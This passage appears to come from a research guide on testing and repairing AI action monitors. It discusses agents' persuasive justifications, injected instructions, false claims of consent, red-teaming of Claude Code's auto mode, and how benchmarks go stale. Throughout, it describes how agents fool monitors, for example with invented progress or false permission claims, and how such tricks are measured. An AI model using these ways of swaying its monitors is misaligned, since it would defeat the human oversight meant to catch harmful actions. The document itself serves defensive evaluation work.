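Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the monitor's input so that they can't sway it. It also removes tool results, mainly to keep out injected instructions, and the monitor rarely needs them. If a planted instruction gets the agent to send secret keys to an outside address, the monitor doesn't need to see the instruction, because sending the keys goes against the user's wishes whatever prompted it.

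The monitor also did worse on the overeager actions when it could read both. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The monitor had the fewest misses when the user's messages were removed too, leaving only tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore kept the user's messages. It gives no figures for the comparison.

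The main drawback is that the monitor can't determine how an agent chose its target. In the branch case, a careful agent might look up who created each branch and delete only the user's own, while a careless one might guess from the names. If both issue the same command, the monitor has to either block the careful agent or allow the careless one.

*Gaming the Judge* found a similar drawback in judges of web sessions. Removing the agents' original, unmanipulated reasoning made many judges recognize fewer of the real successes, with a drop of up to 13 percentage points for o4-mini. The judges probably misread some actions without the reasoning to explain them. An action monitor would instead raise more false alarms, though the loss may be smaller because a shell command usually reveals more about its effect than a click on a web page.

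There is also a case for reading more of what the agent writes. An agent can take a step that looks routine, such as copying a file, for a purpose that appears only in its reasoning. A monitor that sees only the action will miss that purpose. Anthropic replies that monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning are complementary. An agent that conceals its intent can still trigger a block rule when it acts, and a separate monitor that reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes automated code review at OpenAI as a further layer that complements the other two.

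This reply is convincing as long as the reasoning monitor can't approve anything. An agent writes its justification for whoever decides on its request, but uses its private reasoning mostly to work on the task, so the reasoning is the better place to look for intent. However, the reasoning can contain the same persuasive claims. If the reasoning monitor can only add blocks, those claims can't get an action approved after the action monitor has rejected it. The drawback is that the reasoning monitor adds its own false alarms.

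Hiding text won't repair every kind of miss, since Anthropic's monitor misjudged consent even without the agent's text.

### Warnings, rubrics and more computation

For monitors that have to read the agent's text, the simplest change is to add a warning to their instructions. *Gaming the Judge* tested a prompt that told judges not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the user's goal, the actions and the screenshots. The table shows by how many percentage points invented progress raised the share of failed sessions that judges accepted.

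| Judge | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning removed more than half of the effect for the two judges that were least swayed without it, a third for GPT-4o, and only a ninth for Pixtral.

The researchers also tried a rubric, in which the judge first listed the key points the task required and then assessed the session against them. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. With either remedy, invented progress still raised several judges' wrong acceptances by ten points or more.

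Extra computation also helped, mostly against confident wording. One method took a majority vote over several verdicts from the judge on the same session. Using 32 verdicts instead of 4 cut the rise in GPT-4o's wrong acceptances from about 23% to 15% for confident wording, but only from about 93% to 84% for invented progress. (These seem to be increases relative to the judge's starting rate, not percentage points.) Voting can cancel errors that vary from run to run, but it does little when the judge accepts the same false statement nearly every time. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 eight times the reasoning budget reduced the effect of invented progress from about 36% to 22%.

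Removing the reasoning or adding a strong warning cut the flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but the judges also recognized 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the real successes. The judges that accepted the fewest manipulated failures also recognized the fewest successes. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these remedies mostly made the judges stricter, without helping them tell real progress from invented progress.

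In the JUPE experiment on image questions, Cai and colleagues tested five different sentences, adding one at a time to the instructions of ten judges who were reading persuasive explanations.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
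| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The two warnings changed almost nothing on average. Adding a sentence that asked for caution worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points lost to the explanations, and judges also rejected more right answers. Discriminability, calculated from the averages in the table, was 0.52 without the sentence and 0.55 with it, so nearly all of the gain came from a stricter decision criterion.

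Two small Gemma models account for about three-quarters of that average gain. Among the other eight judges, the rejection rate for wrong answers rose by only 2 percentage points on average, and for two of them it fell slightly. Asking for a summary first had an average effect of about zero, but it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection of wrong answers from 15.7% to 31.1% and lowered Gemma 3-12B's from 25.8% to 15.8%. A tester can't choose among these sentences without trying them on the actual monitor.

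Working out an answer first is more promising for a judge that is good at the task. When Gemini 3 Flash, which answered the most questions correctly in JUPE, did this, it rejected 37.4% of wrong answers, up from 30.8%, while its rejection of right answers barely changed (5.2% to 5.4%). The test had fewer than a hundred answers of each kind, so the gain could be partly luck. A monitor could similarly decide from the user's messages and the command alone, then read the justification and state which fact, if any, should change the verdict.

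The two papers' results on warnings may differ because the warnings themselves differed. The warning in *Gaming the Judge* directed judges to evidence that could settle the question, while those in JUPE mentioned only the danger. A warning to a monitor should therefore probably name what to check, such as the user's own words about the branches.

Changing the prompt may not be enough to correct errors about consent, however. Anthropic tried this when its monitor misread consent, and reports that it found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

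### Checking claims against facts

A monitor warned to doubt a statement can do better if it also has a way to check whether the statement is true.

Suppose an agent tries to push code to a server and explains that the destination is a private repository. A monitor that sees only the command and the explanation has to guess whether the explanation is true. In Claude Code, software now looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, and gives the result to the monitor before the push runs. The monitor compares that result with a rule, for example that code from a team's private repository shouldn't go to a public one, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of the destination.

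Anthropic added this check because the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on its destination. It also wrote rules that separate secrets from other sensitive or confidential information and specify where the agent may access and share each. The monitor couldn't apply those rules reliably without the lookup.

The git status check works the same way. The command "git reset --hard" discards uncommitted changes, which are edits not yet saved to the project's history. An agent might say there is nothing to lose. Before such a command runs, the monitor now gets a list of files with uncommitted changes. If the list is empty, the agent is right about uncommitted work. If the files contain a day's work, the monitor can check whether the user agreed to lose it.

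OpenAI lets its reviewer run read-only checks, which are more flexible than a fixed lookup, but the reviewer has to recognize when it needs a fact.

Several experiments suggest that judges do better with evidence than with someone's account of it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), model judges answering questions about an article did best when they read it themselves, and worse when they read only other models' arguments and quotations from it. This was true even of the weakest judge. Similarly, Trębacz (2025), in a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that a code reviewer with access to the whole repository did much better than one that saw only the proposed change.

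When the monitor can't read all the evidence, software can at least verify parts of an argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about short stories that the judge couldn't see. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a tool, a model defending a wrong answer could make up a different story.

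Verification covers only what the agent chooses to mention, though. A justification for deleting the branches could quote the user's request to clean up and leave out a later message asking the agent to wait. The quotation would pass the check. A monitor that may have to judge whether the user consented therefore needs all of the user's messages, or at least a way to search them that the agent doesn't control.

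The lookup also has to use a source that the agent can't edit. A result limited to "public", "private" or "trusted" leaves no room for an argument, unlike the full text of a ticket.

The main drawback of this remedy is that developers have to build each lookup separately, and many disputed facts can't be looked up. Software can report who created a branch, for example, but not what the user meant by "old". In those cases the monitor can ask the user. For a few kinds of harm, the operator can also take the decision away from the monitor. Anthropic designed its monitor never to approve actions in a category called hard denies, which includes sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Because even a true justification can't get the action approved, a hard deny makes sense only where legitimate requests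 are rare and a wrong approval would do serious harm.

### Hearing the other side

An agent's justification gives only the case for approval, so a second model could argue against it. Researchers have tested this idea for some years in work on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones.

In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assign, right or wrong, while a judge asks questions. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. A monitor that reads an agent's justification is in roughly the position of a consultancy judge, except that most requests it sees are harmless.

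Khan and colleagues compared the two in 2024, using the short stories and two possible answers to each question.

| What the judge had | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Making the consultant models more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy, but making the debater models more persuasive raised it, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

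Later that year, Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. Debate again beat consultancy on every type of task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. One judge, the same model as the debaters, did worse with the debate than without it.

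Consultancy is also an easy opponent to beat. In these experiments the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. They propose measuring how much a procedure rewards honesty instead:

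log p(true) − log p(false)

The score is ln p(true) − ln p(false), where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer when an adviser argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that it gives the wrong answer when an adviser argues for that. If the judge believes an honest adviser with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the score is 0.29. A score of zero means that lying works as well as telling the truth. A tester could compare how often a monitor accepts the same claim of approval when the ticket supports the claim and when it doesn't.

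Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment with 100 maths questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored best. Consultancy scored worse than having the judge read a single argument without replying, and worse than having no adviser. They conclude that conversing with the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate. One weak judge is limited evidence, but the result is a reason not to let an agent argue with the monitor after a refusal. Claude Code and Codex avoid this by requiring the agent to take a different action.

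Real agents choose which position to argue for and are usually right, so the most relevant experiments let the adviser choose its answer. Kenton and colleagues found that judges followed a lone adviser about as readily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but did slightly worse when the adviser was right.

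Recchia and colleagues found part of the same pattern in people. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four hard questions with help from a GPT-3.5 model that was right on three of them. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. An exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better (73% against 69%). Participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer.

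In the second study, 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions made no significant difference (73% against 74%), and after their research both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. A model's own list of things to check is therefore a weak safeguard. The same may apply when an agent proposes how a monitor should verify its claims.

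Nobody in these studies tested an objector on permission requests, where the high approval rate would be a serious problem. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests. A model told to argue against every request would have objected to 713 actions that the reviewer considered acceptable, and some of those objections would probably have persuaded it. A team that wants to try debate could call the objector only for irreversible actions or when the monitor's verdict changes after it reads the justification.

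### The Apollo Research pilot

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges in experiments. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's auto mode in a two-week pilot, which is the best public example of someone repairing a deployed action monitor and then checking the repair.

Apollo Research looked for faults by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, using existing benchmarks, and conducting a more dynamic form of red teaming (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations.

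Anthropic's fix was mainly to give the monitor more context about repository visibility, git state and data-handling rules. The fix therefore relied more on checking claims than on warnings.

To verify the fix, Apollo ran the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

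The 2% matters because it applies to a much larger group, the attacks the monitor had already caught. Anthropic doesn't give a starting miss rate for the held-out set alone. If it was also 12%, the monitor originally missed 12 of every 100 attacks and caught 88. After the fix, it would have caught 6 of those 12 but missed nearly 2 of the 88, leaving about 8 misses. The new errors would have cancelled almost a third of the gain. A team that retests only the failures it set out to fix won't notice such losses.

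The held-out set makes the result persuasive. If Anthropic had retested only the attacks it had worked on, the improvement could have come from rules that recognized those particular attacks. The published account doesn't report the number of attacks or whether the false-alarm rate changed, however, so some of the improvement could have come from the monitor becoming stricter overall. The kind of fix makes this less likely, because facts about a destination should help a monitor allow safe pushes as well as block unsafe ones.

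The pilot doesn't measure resistance to justifications, because auto mode hides most of the agent's text. Anthropic also warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Apollo Research drew four lessons for developers of monitors, each involving a trade-off. A monitor can step in when the agent introduces a risky change, but this may block work that would never have done harm. Waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to stop it. The monitor needs informed consent from users, but can't keep interrupting tasks that run for hours or days. It needs information about which destinations are safe for which data. It also needs enough context to decide, but more context raises costs, slows decisions, increases exposure to injected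 instructions and, by lengthening the input, reduces accuracy.

If justifications sway a monitor, other teams can use the same loop to repair it. The people who fix the monitor should see only some of the failed items, and someone else should hold back the rest for testing. The held-out items should also include harmless actions with true justifications, and the team should count the verdicts that got worse as well as those that got better.

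### Choosing a remedy

The pattern of errors across the versions of each item usually points to a first remedy to try.

| Pattern in the test | First change to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor allows more harmful and more harmless actions, and discriminability is stable | A stricter threshold, or an instruction to be conservative | More false alarms |
| Plain justifications sway it as much as false ones | Hide the agent's text | The monitor can't tell where a target came from |
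| False claims about a destination or unsaved work win approval | Have software look up the fact | Engineering work for each fact |
| False claims of permission win approval | Show the monitor the user's own messages or the ticket, and have it ask the user when they don't settle the matter | More text to read and more interruptions |
| It blocks authorized actions even when the justification is true | Give it a way to confirm the claim | Engineering work, and more exposure to injected text |
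| It gives way after several attempts | Require a different action after a refusal, and limit the attempts | Some legitimate requests need the user |
| It allows harmful actions even without a justification | Improve its rules and context, since hiding text won't help | Depends on the cause |
| A rare but very costly kind of harm still gets through | Deny that kind of action outright | Users must run legitimate cases themselves |

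When a monitor shows several of these patterns at once, it is best to make one change at a time and rerun the whole test after each, because the remedies can interfere with one another. For example, hiding the agent's text may make a warning about it pointless, and a stricter instruction added before a lookup may leave the monitor blocking pushes that the lookup has shown to be safe. Where the pattern allows it, the lookup should come first, because it is the change most likely to reduce misses without adding false alarms.

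## Keeping the test set from going stale

If a monitor passes a good test in January, passing the same test in December may be weaker evidence that it works. By then its developers have seen the results and adjusted the monitor, agents explain themselves better, and the company may have changed its rules about who can delete what. Five kinds of change make a test set stale, and they distort the results in different ways.

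| Change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Better writer models appear | The monitor looks harder to sway than it is |
| Developers tune the monitor on the items | The monitor looks harder to sway than it is |
| Items leak into training data | The monitor usually looks harder to sway than it is |
| New tools or policies change the right verdict | A monitor that follows the current rules looks worse than it is, and one that follows the old rules looks better |
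| All good monitors score alike | Each score may be right, but the test no longer shows which monitor is better |

As writer models improve, the measured miss rate on an old test set stays the same while the true rate rises, because the test contains weaker justifications than agents now write. Tuning and leakage lower the measured rate more than the true one. In all three cases the monitor looks better than it is, so the people who built it have little reason to look for the error.

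### When all good monitors score alike

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied converging scores on 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but well below that ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a better kind of model might end.

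They measure saturation with an index based on the best score (s₁), the fifth-best (s₅) and the number of items (n). The first step is to estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

The index is then

exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

It is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and anything above that very high.

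Suppose the best of several monitors gives the right verdict on 98% of 400 items and the fifth-best on 95%. The standard error is √[(0.0196 + 0.0475) / 20], or 0.058. The gap between the two monitors, 0.03, is about half the standard error, and the index is 0.76, which counts as high.

That result depends heavily on dividing by √n in the standard error, where the usual formula divides by n, so 400 items count as only 20. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate. If all 400 items count, the gap is 2.3 standard errors and the index drops to 0.005, in the lowest of the five bands. With the default √n, the tester would need about 8,000 items for the same two scores to give an index below 0.3, where the band called low begins.

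The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular test has gone stale. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n in the index, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same band. A tester who runs two monitors on the same items should compare their verdicts directly, item by item.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top band. The share was 43% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% among those more than five years old. This trend is modest and not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analyzed all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index includes test size in its formula.

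Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The crowdsourced ones were also older on average, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of who wrote a benchmark from the effect of its age. Private test data had no detectable benefit, but only four of the benchmarks were private, far too few to rule one out. The finding is also about whether scores converge, and a private set could keep scores accurate but still saturate because models have become good at the task.

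Adding new items regularly doesn't prevent saturation either. LiveBench, which its makers update to limit leakage, had an index of 0.99, with the top models bunched around 79%. If new items separate the models no better than the old ones did, the scores will still bunch together.

If five monitors block nearly every harmful action and allow nearly every harmless one, whatever the justification, the test set may be saturated because the monitors are good. The tester should check this with justifications from a newer writer model and look at each kind of false claim separately. A saturated set is still useful for checking new versions of a monitor, since a failure on an item that every earlier version passed is a clear warning.

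### Why secrecy isn't enough

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping the items private, the obvious protection against leakage, closes only one of five routes by which a model can get the answers. The examples below apply their categories to a test of a monitor.

| Route | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The items themselves enter the monitor's training data | Keeping them private |
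| Derivative | An item is based on a published incident report that the monitor has read | Using private logs as the source |
| Temporal | The monitor learns later that a software package in the item is malicious | Inventing the package |
| Distributional | The monitor has seen many tests in which a claim of approval is false | Including true claims, and varying the pattern |
| Acquired | A monitor that can read files opens the one with the labels during the test | Isolating the labels and checking the logs |

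The distributional route is the hardest to close, because a monitor can learn the style of a test without seeing any of its items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect in simple classifiers trained on 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts. Their AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on held-back prompts from the training datasets than on a dataset they had never seen. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so each dataset evidently had a recognizable style that could serve as a shortcut.

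A tester who writes 800 items in one batch and holds out half of them has the same problem, because developers who tune a monitor on the other half also tune it to the habits of the people and models that wrote both halves. At least part of the held-out set should therefore come from different writer models and source transcripts.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a much larger gap for guard models, which screen requests to a chatbot. The most accurate of the ten models fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, while another lost only 6.5 points. The 145 new prompts were a small sample and differed in style from the public ones, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from leakage.

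A held-out set also goes stale when developers see only their scores on it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a monitor, all with a true miss rate of 10%, on the same 400 harmful actions. If their errors are independent, the best version will show a miss rate of about 7% by luck, and the team will probably choose it. Bean and colleagues point out that even developers acting in good faith overfit this way, because they keep the methods that happen to suit the test. A tester should therefore record how many decisions each held-out set has informed, and replace the set after a few.

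### When the right verdict changes

In the branch case, the label is "block" because the user didn't authorize the deletion and some of the work exists nowhere else. If the company starts keeping deleted branches for 90 days and lets agents clean up any branch the user owns, the right verdict becomes "allow", but the old test would count a monitor that follows the new policy as missing a bad action. If the company instead stops accepting tickets as approval, the authorized twin should be blocked, and the old test would count a correct block as a false alarm.

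A new tool can change the right verdict for an item even if the policy stays the same. If the monitor couldn't open tickets when the tester wrote the item, the right verdict depended on the rule for claims it can't confirm. Once the monitor can open tickets, it should check the one cited and decide on the facts.

Some labels were wrong from the start, and this matters more as scores rise. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in a well-known set of 500 programming tasks. Three software engineers had reviewed every task before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that one of its models didn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In many of these, the automatic tests rejected correct solutions.

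Those 82 tasks are 16% of the set, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce the official fix or exact details of some tasks. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that has seen the solution is much more likely to pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers. Similarly, a monitor that agrees with every label in a set where some labels are wrong has probably learned the labels.

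The items that every good monitor gets "wrong" are the best place to look for bad labels. But a tester who corrects only those will make every monitor look better, because the test set will still contain labels that wrongly count monitors' mistakes as correct. The tester should also check a random sample of the items the monitors got "right".

### A procedure for refreshing the test

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with people's shopping habits. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set drawn from recent developments. As a warning, they mention datasets for detecting network intrusions that were obsolete within two years but stayed in use for more than a decade.

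Refreshing the test set takes fairly little work with matched items, because the justification, which goes out of date fastest, is also the easiest part to replace. A refresh could go as follows.

1. Compare the current policy, and the list of what the monitor can read, with the versions on file. Have raters relabel every item that a change affects, again before they read any justification.
2. Keep the actions and fact sheets that are still valid, and have newer writer models write new justifications from the same fact sheets, to the same length and with the same checks as before.
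3. Run the old and new justifications on the same monitors, in the same week and with the same settings.
4. Leave a few dozen items completely unchanged in every version, as anchors.
5. Move part of the held-out set to the developers and replace it with new actions, some of them from a new source.
6. Give the result a new version number, and record what changed, which models wrote the texts and who has seen which items.

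Each fact sheet should list the policy rules and facts that its label depends on, so that raters know which items to relabel when one of them changes. If the company changes its rule on tickets, for example, the tester can search for the affected items instead of rereading all of them.

The new writers should again come from several families. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that when the model generating a test shares biases with the model taking it, the test can narrow to weaknesses that both models can already identify. This could happen if a company builds a monitor on its newest model and tests it only with justifications from that model.

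Changes to the system are a better reason to refresh the test set than a fixed schedule. A new model behind the agent changes the explanations the monitor reads, and a new policy or source of information changes how the monitor should respond to them. If none of these has changed in six months, the old justifications are probably still adequate, though repeated use may have made the held-out set a less reliable test.

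### A better monitor or an easier test?

After a refresh, both the monitor and the test may have changed. Suppose the miss rate was 25% for last year's monitor on the old justifications and is 15% for this year's monitor on the new ones. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting results on both versions when a new benchmark adapts an old one, and the invented figures in the table show why. The first two rows contain the two published rates, and all three columns are consistent with them.

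| Miss rate | Better monitor | Easier test | Monitor tuned on the old items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's monitor, old justifications | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| This year's monitor, new justifications | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Last year's monitor, new justifications | 25% | 15% | 18% |
| This year's monitor, old justifications | 15% | 25% | 5% |

In the first column, the new monitor scores 10 points higher than the old one on both sets. In the second, the monitors perform equally well and the new justifications are less persuasive, which can happen even with newer writers if they often decline the task. In the third, the new monitor scores 20 points higher on the old items but only 3 points higher on the new ones.

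The third pattern could also appear if the monitor has become better at resisting the older models' style of argument in general, without having learned particular items. To check, the tester can have the old writer models produce justifications for actions that the developers have never seen. If the monitor resists those too, the improvement is real, but it doesn't extend to newer writers. Providers withdraw old models, so it helps to collect some spare justifications from each model while it is still available.

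The harmless actions need the same four runs, to show whether this year's monitor has only become stricter.

A handful of anchors can't replace the full overlap. If two monitors differ by ten points and disagree on a fifth of the verdicts, the 95% margin on that difference is about 4 points either way with 400 harmful actions, and about 14 with 40 anchors. Anchors are mainly useful over several refreshes, when each overlap adds its own error and the oldest monitors are no longer available. They also go stale faster than other items because every version includes them. If a monitor improves much more on the anchors than on new items, the tester should suspect tuning or leakage and replace the anchors.

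The tester can also save an open model as a reference and run it unchanged for years. Nobody can tune the saved copy on the items, so its miss rate on each version of the test set tracks how persuasive the justifications are, at least to that model. A frontier monitor may respond differently, so the open model should supplement the overlap.

### Why retirement rules are rare

Nearly everyone who builds benchmarks knows they go out of date, but few update them. Of the five developers of safety benchmarks whom Li and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updated his. He estimated an expiration date for each dataset he published, because he considered a prompt valid only until he had shared it with someone. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Their reasons included the cost, the difficulty of getting new data, and not knowing whether anyone used the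 benchmark.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, add more self-interested reasons why old benchmarks stay in use. A new version breaks the continuity of a leaderboard and can undermine earlier claims, and companies have little incentive to abandon a test on which their models do well. They recommend writing a retirement plan when creating the benchmark, before anyone has an interest in protecting their score.

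They also distinguish between partial and full retirement. Leaked items or a few wrong labels may require only partial retirement, where the tester removes or corrects the affected items and explains how to read earlier results. Full retirement is for a test whose task or basic assumptions no longer apply. For example, if a product stops passing the agent's written reason to the monitor, even a test with good items has nothing left to measure if it puts its justifications in that field.

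A company that tests its own monitor is better placed than most academic developers to keep the test set current, because it knows when the policy changes, has new transcripts, and learns of incidents the test didn't cover. Industry participants in Li and colleagues' study described internal evaluations that constantly adapt to such information. But the company also has an incentive to drop the items its monitor fails, so someone outside the team that builds the monitor should decide when to retire an item.

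### What to publish

Publishing the items lets other people check the labels against the fact sheets and notice flaws in the set, such as every harmful item mentioning production servers. But published items can enter training data, and other teams can tune their monitors on them. Justifications that swayed a named monitor could also help someone get a harmful action past it.

Some parts of the test are riskier to publish than others. A fact sheet about four git branches is of little use to an attacker, but a collection of successful false claims, or the instructions for writing them, could be quite useful. A tester can therefore publish the policy, the labelling guide, the scoring code, the counts for every version of the items, and a sample of actions with their fact sheets and plain justifications. Outside auditors can examine the adversarial justifications and the current held-out set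 under an agreement not to share them.

Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the items, so that others can make new ones instead of trusting a fixed set. This works well for the situations and their labels. But a procedure for generating adversarial justifications can be misused about as easily as the justifications themselves, so the case for withholding it is stronger than for most benchmarks.

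Testers can reasonably release retired items later, because leakage no longer matters for them. But the items can still be misused, so testers should hold back any justification that still works on monitors in use.

OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings for anything posted online. A canary string is a unique piece of text that developers can use to find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers filter for the string, but a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on the test items. A similar marker in the file of labels would help show whether a monitor had opened that file during the test.

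Running private items on a monitor hosted by another company sends them to that company, so the tester should check how long the company keeps the data and whether it may train on it. When nobody outside the company can know what a monitor has seen, the report should say so, which is why Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer on their disclosure form. Very few evaluations disclose even that much. None of the 38 documents in their audit addressed all five routes, and only about 5% fully reported a control against direct leakage, although the two coders disagreed often enough that the percentage is approximate.
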